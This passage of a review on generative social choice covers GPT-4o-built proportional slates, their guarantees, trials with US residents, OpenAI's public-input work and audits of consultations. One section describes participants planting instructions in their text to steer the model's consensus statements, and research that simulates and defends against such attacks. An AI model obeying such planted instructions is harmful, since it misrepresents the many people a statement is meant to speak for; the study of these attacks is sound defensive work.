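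No other algorithm could do much better. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a rating slack smaller than 2*β* + *δ*, or a size factor as low as (1/*μ*)·*w*/(*wγ* + 1), where *w* is the number of statements on the slate. In the example, the limit on the size factor is 1.11 for five statements and 1.31 for 20, and it approaches 1.39 as the slate grows. There may therefore be some room to improve the size factor on short slates, but little on long ones.

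The theorem requires *β* to limit the error for every participant and every possible statement, so GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 does not justify setting *β* to about 1. The average would also be 0.93 if 84.5% of predictions were perfect and the rest were off by the full six points. With *β* = 3, the slack would be six levels, and the guarantee would rule nothing out on a seven-point scale. No one can measure *γ* and *δ* directly for real opinions either, because the best possible statement is unknown.

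To see what happens short of the worst case, Boehmer and colleagues simulated 60 participants with random opinions on five issues, so that a computer could find the perfect answers and then add errors of a chosen size. Without errors, the slates satisfied cBJR in all 100 runs. With *β* = *δ* = 1 and *γ* = *μ* = 0.85, they violated it in 45 runs, and with *β* = *δ* = 2 and *γ* = *μ* = 0.7, in all 100. But on average, the violations were much milder than the theorem allows.

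### PROSE

The Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE) implements the word-budget method using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. It needs only some text from each person and a total length for the slate, without a questionnaire or example ratings.

Its discriminative query combines two scores, because GPT-4o tended to rate short, generic statements too favourably. One score measures how far the person would agree with the statement, and the other how many of the person's specific points it includes. A statement that leaves out all the specifics loses one point. The generative query again forms groups of similar people and has GPT-4o write a statement for each group.

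To save money, PROSE tries only 17 lengths on the drug reviews described below, from two to 80 words, while the proof requires trying every length up to the full budget of 160. The theorem as stated would therefore not cover PROSE even if its error rates were known.

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on four datasets. Three contained 80 patient reviews each. Two of these were about a birth control pill, one with an even spread of star ratings and the other with an uneven spread, and the third was about a weight-loss drug. They gave PROSE the reviews but not the star ratings. The fourth contained comments from 41 participants in the Polis discussion in Bowling Green, and the budget for it was 164 words.

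The first of the four rival methods was a variant of PROSE, similar to the original method, that chose five statements of any length. The second clustered the participants and wrote one statement per cluster. The last two each used a single prompt to ask GPT-4o for a proportional slate, one with the participants' texts and the other with only the topic. Each cell of the table gives the average score for participants' assigned statements (from 1 to 6), followed by the share of tested statements that violated cBJR.

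| | Birth control, even | Birth control, uneven | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42; 19% | 3.87; 14% | 3.39; 10% | 3.54; 5% |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05; 31% | 3.11; 34% | 3.20; 20% | 2.76; 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14; 30% | 3.28; 23% | 3.02; 17% | 2.79; 37% |
| One prompt with texts | 2.76; 65% | 3.10; 36% | 2.75; 39% | 3.06; 13% |
| One prompt with topic only | 2.58; 68% | 2.77; 41% | 3.15; 19% | 2.54; 32% |

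PROSE had the best figures throughout, although the five-statement slates were two to three times as long. The difference in average scores was significant at the 5% level in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were on the weight-loss drug, against the five-statement variant (p = 0.224) and the prompt with only the topic (p = 0.053). Some of the other results were only just significant, such as p = 0.041 against clustering on the first birth control dataset. Ten of the differences remain significant after a strict correction for making 16 comparisons.

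A second GPT-4o procedure, which generates several steps of reasoning before giving a score, rated these slates in place of patients and residents. Boehmer and colleagues checked both procedures against the real votes of 51 people in the full Bowling Green discussion. For 84% of the people, each procedure gave a higher average score to the statements the person had upvoted than to those they had downvoted.

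The researchers consider the two procedures fairly independent because the gaps between those averages had a correlation of only 0.13. But both procedures failed for the same four people, whereas independent errors would produce only about one such case. The numbers are small, but they suggest that two prompts to the same model share some weaknesses. The low correlation is also partly a bad sign, since two accurate measures of the same opinions should agree.

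The search for violations was also narrow, covering 100 statements per dataset, all of which PROSE had generated and could have selected while building its slate. Statements from another source might have revealed more objections. But a single violation is enough to break cBJR, so according to this judge, none of PROSE's four slates satisfied the rule exactly with the assignments it had made.

The slates are rather repetitive. Six of the 19 statements for Bowling Green are about traffic, and two for the birth control pill differ only in whether the side effects "settle down" or "subside". Boehmer and colleagues attribute this to the rule working from high rating levels down to lower ones. A long statement that suits a large group often just misses the required support at a high level. The rule then selects a short statement that suits part of the group and removes its supporters from consideration.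 When the rule reaches a lower level, the long statement has too few supporters left to be selected.

Each PROSE run took between 31 and 65 minutes and used 9.6 to 25.4 million tokens (word fragments) of input, about five times as much as the five-statement variant. That is manageable for a public consultation, but in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider the many model calls unsuitable for a chatbot that must consult simulated people while a user waits. Their alternative picks a small, representative set of simulated people to answer each question. Its guarantee still depends on accurate predictions and weakens as the simulations diverge from the people they represent.

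### Bias and planted instructions

In conference slides from July 2025, Boehmer and colleagues argue that trusting the queries is enough to trust the whole process. By the same logic, a bias in the queries affects the whole process, and it may not show in the average accuracy. Suppose that GPT-4o consistently overestimates how much a minority likes a mainstream statement. The voting rule would assign those people to the statement and treat them as represented, and a judge based on the same model might not detect the error. A model may also write more statements, or better ones, for views it is biased towards. The wording of the prompt can also matter, since *Probable but Not Valid* cites evidence that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options.

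Deliberate manipulation is another threat. The prompts include participants' text, so someone could submit instructions to the model instead of an opinion. In a discriminative query, which covers one person, this would mainly distort that person's predicted ratings, but in a generative query it could change a statement meant to represent many others. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis simulates such attacks on model-written consensus statements, using data from a 2023 deliberation in the UK, and examines how their success varied with the balance of opinion and the style of argument. It also tests a defence that combines detecting planted instructions, converting opinions into a structured form, and training the model to resist.

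For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants would vote on the finished slate together with statements that other participants had written, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a BJR violation. If one did, they could rerun the process or choose a slate that satisfies BJR from the statements people had voted on. Even with a thoroughly corrupted model, the outcome would then be no worse, by this standard, than that of an ordinary vote on submitted statements. The check requires a second round of voting, and it cannot detect a better statement that nobody wrote.

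## Two trials with US residents, and the use of slates in deciding how AI behaves

Fish and colleagues tried the whole method twice on US residents, asking about chatbot personalisation in 2023 and abortion in 2024. Each time, 100 people wrote down their views, the method turned these into five statements, and 100 new people rated them. The earlier tests of the generative query had used predicted ratings rather than ratings from real people.

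### Chatbot personalisation

The question, taken from a list supplied by OpenAI, was how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes and preferences, and where the limits should be. Four of the five resulting statements were about privacy or user control, and the other was about truthfulness.

The researchers labelled participants' answers by hand and found that 72 of 100 had raised privacy or user control and 48 had raised truthfulness. One place out of five may therefore be slightly too few for truthfulness. But at least 20 people had raised both, and we can't tell from the counts which mattered more to them.

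Fish and colleagues then assigned the 100 new participants to the statements, 20 to each. Seventy-five felt that their assigned statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", and 18 "mostly". The other seven chose "somewhat" or lower. Nobody rated any of the other four statements higher than their assigned one.

A violation of balanced justified representation (BJR) would require a coalition of 20 of the 25 people who were less than perfectly represented. At least 13 of the 20 would already be "mostly" represented, so all 20 would have to feel perfectly represented by a single new statement. That seems unlikely, since even the seven least satisfied people had different complaints. Four doubted that companies would keep data safe or respect users' privacy choices, and three thought that using all the available data was worth the risk to privacy.

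The high ratings are limited evidence of support. The raters had read only an introduction to the topic, while the first group had spent considerable time on specific scenarios, and it is easy to endorse privacy before considering its drawbacks. The researchers also point out that each group of 20 clearly preferred its own statement, but some such preference was inevitable because they had used the ratings to form the groups. The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison slate, since five statements from a single prompt might have scored just as well.

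### Abortion

The 2024 trial covered a more divisive topic and added a comparison slate of five statements, which GPT-4o wrote in response to a single prompt containing the written answers of all 100 people. The new participants rated all ten statements in random order, on the scale from 0 to 6. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating.

| | Slate from the voting rule | Slate from one prompt |
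|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People captured "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| People captured "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| People captured less than "well" (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest coalition with an objection | 5 | 9 |

The last row comes from testing each slate against the other's five statements. Neither slate came close to violating BJR, which would have taken a coalition of 20.

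The voting rule's slate has three pro-choice statements that are hard to tell apart. All three describe abortion as a woman's own decision and differ mainly in whether they stress her doctor, access to care or privacy. The fourth statement is that abortion should be illegal in most cases because human life is sacred from conception. The fifth opposes abortion as a form of birth control, accepts it when the mother's life is in danger or early on after rape or incest, and recommends education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

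This split fits the views of the people who wrote the answers. Fish and colleagues matched each person to their favourite of the survey's five example statements, dividing a person between statements when there was a tie. The two pro-choice examples got 59.7 people, which is almost exactly three places out of five. The example that would restrict abortion to certain circumstances got 17, and the one that would make it illegal got 15. The remaining 8.3 people favoured a limit after the first trimester. No statement on the slate represents them, but they are too few to claim a place on their own.

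The single prompt produced a more varied slate, with two pro-choice statements and one each for a time limit, a ban with exceptions and a total ban. If about 60% of the raters were also pro-choice, some of them had to take a statement that suited them less well. This probably explains the coalition of nine, whose members would have preferred one of the voting rule's pro-choice statements. The coalition of five on the other side wanted the total ban, which the voting rule's slate lacks. The single prompt's slate therefore better shows the range of positions, but the voting rule's more repetitive slate better reflects how common each position is.

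The difference in ratings is small. If two separate groups had rated the slates, a gap of 84 to 78 people in the top two levels could easily be chance. The same 100 people rated both, which makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but it is still one trial on one topic. The absolute figures are also a best case, because the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing the ratings. BJR allows this, since it only requires that some suitable assignment exist, but it would raise the figures for any slate with a reasonable range of views.

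The coalition test is also limited, because a coalition could object using any possible statement and the researchers tried only five. The theorem guarantees BJR only for the people whose opinions went into the process, while the trial tests whether a slate built from 100 people also suits 100 others. Both groups matched the US population by gender and 2020 vote but were younger than average.

Some people in both surveys seem to have let a language model answer for them. The researchers removed nine submissions for this reason, including one with a notice about reaching GPT-4o's free limit. If many such answers went undetected, the method would partly be summarising chatbot output instead of people's opinions.

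### OpenAI and public input

The personalisation trial was part of collective alignment, a wider effort to let the public help decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being, and that it cared more about improving the process than about the answers. It expected each team to involve at least 500 people, while the two personalisation surveys involved 200 in total.

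Nearly 1,000 teams applied for the grants. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarised what the ten winners had learned. It credited the generative social choice team with a method that shows the range of opinion while finding some common ground. Other findings complicate the use of any method based on a single survey. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. OpenAI also announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and run pilots that used the grant projects' prototypes to steer its models.

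OpenAI used a different method in the exercise it described in August 2025, which concerned the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had already mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive topics, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

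OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

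This account does not mention generative social choice, a slate or a guarantee of representation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) refers to collective alignment as one source of public feedback, again without describing the method. There is therefore no public evidence that OpenAI has used generative social choice to decide how a model behaves. However, OpenAI paid for the first trial and said it would run pilots with the grant projects' prototypes.

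OpenAI's 2025 exercise concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and left disagreement among them to future research. Generative social choice might have helped with this, because a slate is designed to preserve such disagreement.

### From a slate to a model's behaviour

When the statements in a slate conflict, someone still has to decide whether a model should follow the majority, look for a compromise, or let users choose. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several sets of default behaviour for people with different values. Each statement could then be the basis of one set, but this would not work for rules that have to apply to everybody, such as limits on dangerous information.

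BJR does not constrain this choice. A company could publish a perfectly proportional slate and then act only on the statement it liked best. Even if it tried to honour all five, the guarantee would cover only how well the statements represent people, not the rules that someone later derives from them.

The statements are also too general to serve as rules. For example, two people who both want a chatbot to protect privacy may disagree about whether it should remember that a user has an illness. The Model Spec has the same problem despite being far longer. OpenAI notes that its guidance on fulfilling requests from across the spectrum of opinion could be read in many ways, which would lead to different rankings of the same responses.

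During drafting, OpenAI's reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as mass manipulation, and were less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority. There are good reasons for this, since a person who ranks four answers to one prompt can't see what happens when millions of people use the same rule. But it leaves the final decision with the company. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and lists this among the limitations.

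Training then has to make the model follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the text, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches a model to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, so it behaves differently in a new setting. Somebody who recognised their own view on a slate would find it very hard to trace that view through all these steps to a chatbot's answer.

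OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the latest version of the Spec around five core values so that models can use judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. A slate of short opinion statements could inform values like these more easily than it could inform detailed rules, but the model would then have to do more of the interpretation.

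### Predictions in place of participation

A slate raises a question of legitimacy even if nobody objects to it, because a model predicts what people would think of each statement, and they may never find out which one it assigned to them. Fish and colleagues accept that neither accurate predictions nor treating all participants alike is enough to make a process democratic. For important decisions, they address this with the final vote on the slate and participants' own statements.

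In a full vote among 100 people who had each submitted a statement, everyone would have to rate about 105 statements, including the slate. Asking each person about only some of them would reduce the work but make the check less certain. The 2023 version of the paper also suggests a more demanding alternative, in which people vote on proposals from both participants and models at every step where the rule would otherwise use a generative query. According to the paper, this sacrifices much of the method's ability to handle large groups.

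A finding from another of the grant projects supports the idea of a final vote. OpenAI reports that the Collective Dialogues team found the public still saw a process with AI-written policy clauses as trustworthy and legitimate when it also included steps without AI, such as expert selection of clauses or a vote on the finished policy.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment on how people feel about being represented by a model. They had 746 US participants divide a budget between four priorities for AI safety in three ways. In one, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took part in the discussion for them. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

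Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues conclude that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% is based on a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The effect sizes imply 58% for the direct comparison between the three processes, and only 40% for ratings given during the discussions.

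Nobody in the experiment talked to another human, so the comparison may also understate or overstate the appeal of taking part in person. Participants split about evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among people. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled".

People who are absent from a discussion also can't change their minds during it. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. Generative social choice involves no discussion. It uses the opinions people hold when they finish the survey, so it is better suited to recording views than to developing them.

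Generative social choice does avoid one problem with agents that argue for people. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that people got a budget closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write more, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did agents running on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. In generative social choice, the rule counts everyone as one person when it looks for a group of 20, however forcefully they write. A longer answer may still help its author, because it gives the model more to base its predictions on.

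### Auditing representation

The same standards of representation can also be used to check summaries produced by others. Mistakes in such summaries already affect AI policy. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy. The government used language models, with human review, to process over 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Mahajan compared the official six-sentence summaries on two topics with what people had written, using a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

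On average, participants' answers were 9.1% and 8.0% less similar to the closest sentence in the official summary than to the closest of six randomly chosen answers. Some of this difference may be due to style, because members of the public write more like one another than like a government department.

Mahajan also classes 16.9% of participants on one topic and 15.3% on the other as effectively excluded, meaning that their similarity score is more than one standard deviation below the average. These totals are not very informative in themselves, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls that far below the average. The differences between groups are more informative. 88.1% of the group that distrusted technology and its oversight were excluded, as were 78.6% of the critics of educational technology, but none of the people interested in workforce skills were.

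Justified representation (JR) would not necessarily have helped the first of these groups, which had 193 members out of 2,757. In a six-sentence summary, JR entitles only groups of at least 460 to a sentence. But two other groups on the same topic rejected AI or doubted that it could be trusted. Together, the three groups had 929 members, so they could have claimed a sentence if half of those members had agreed on one.

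De, Gelauff and colleagues, including Procaccia, apply JR directly in *Question the Questions* (2025). They studied 12 sessions from three online deliberations in which participants proposed questions for a panel of experts and a moderator picked a few. Meta held two of the deliberations, forums on AI chatbots and AI agents with participants from eight countries in all.

In this audit, a coalition has an objection if there is a proposed question that every member likes more than any member likes anything on the slate. The audit finds the largest such coalition and divides its size by *n*/*k*, the number of people a group needs to deserve a place on the slate. A result above 1 generally means that the slate violates JR. Half of the moderators' 12 slates violated it. The worst result was 2.23, in a 2023 session on chatbots, where about 60 people shared an objection and 27 would have been enough.

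Slates written by GPT-4o from a single prompt were usually better, but their average score was still above 1 in three sessions. Choosing the best of 100 such slates brought the score below 0.6 in every session, as did using an optimisation program to select from the participants' own questions. In the eight sessions on US political reform, which had at most 65 questions each, the best GPT-4o slate was better than the program's slate three times, worse twice and tied three times. In the four sessions on AI, which had 164 to 293 questions each, the program's slate was always better, usually with about half the score.

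This is a useful warning for generative social choice, since it suggests that a large group may already have written what it needs. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4o, though, because the program searched for the lowest possible score, while GPT-4o had only 100 attempts and no information about how the audit would score them. A newer model or a better procedure might also close the gap.

The audit also relies on a guess about what people want. It assumes that they like a question to the extent that it resembles the one they proposed, which De and colleagues could not check with the participants. It tests slates only against submitted questions, and the researchers leave the stronger BJR standard to future work. But the audit is fast enough to use during an event, and the researchers have built it into a deliberation platform that organisers have used in more than 50 countries. Moderators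 can now compare several slates before the experts answer, and show participants which of their questions each slate reflects.
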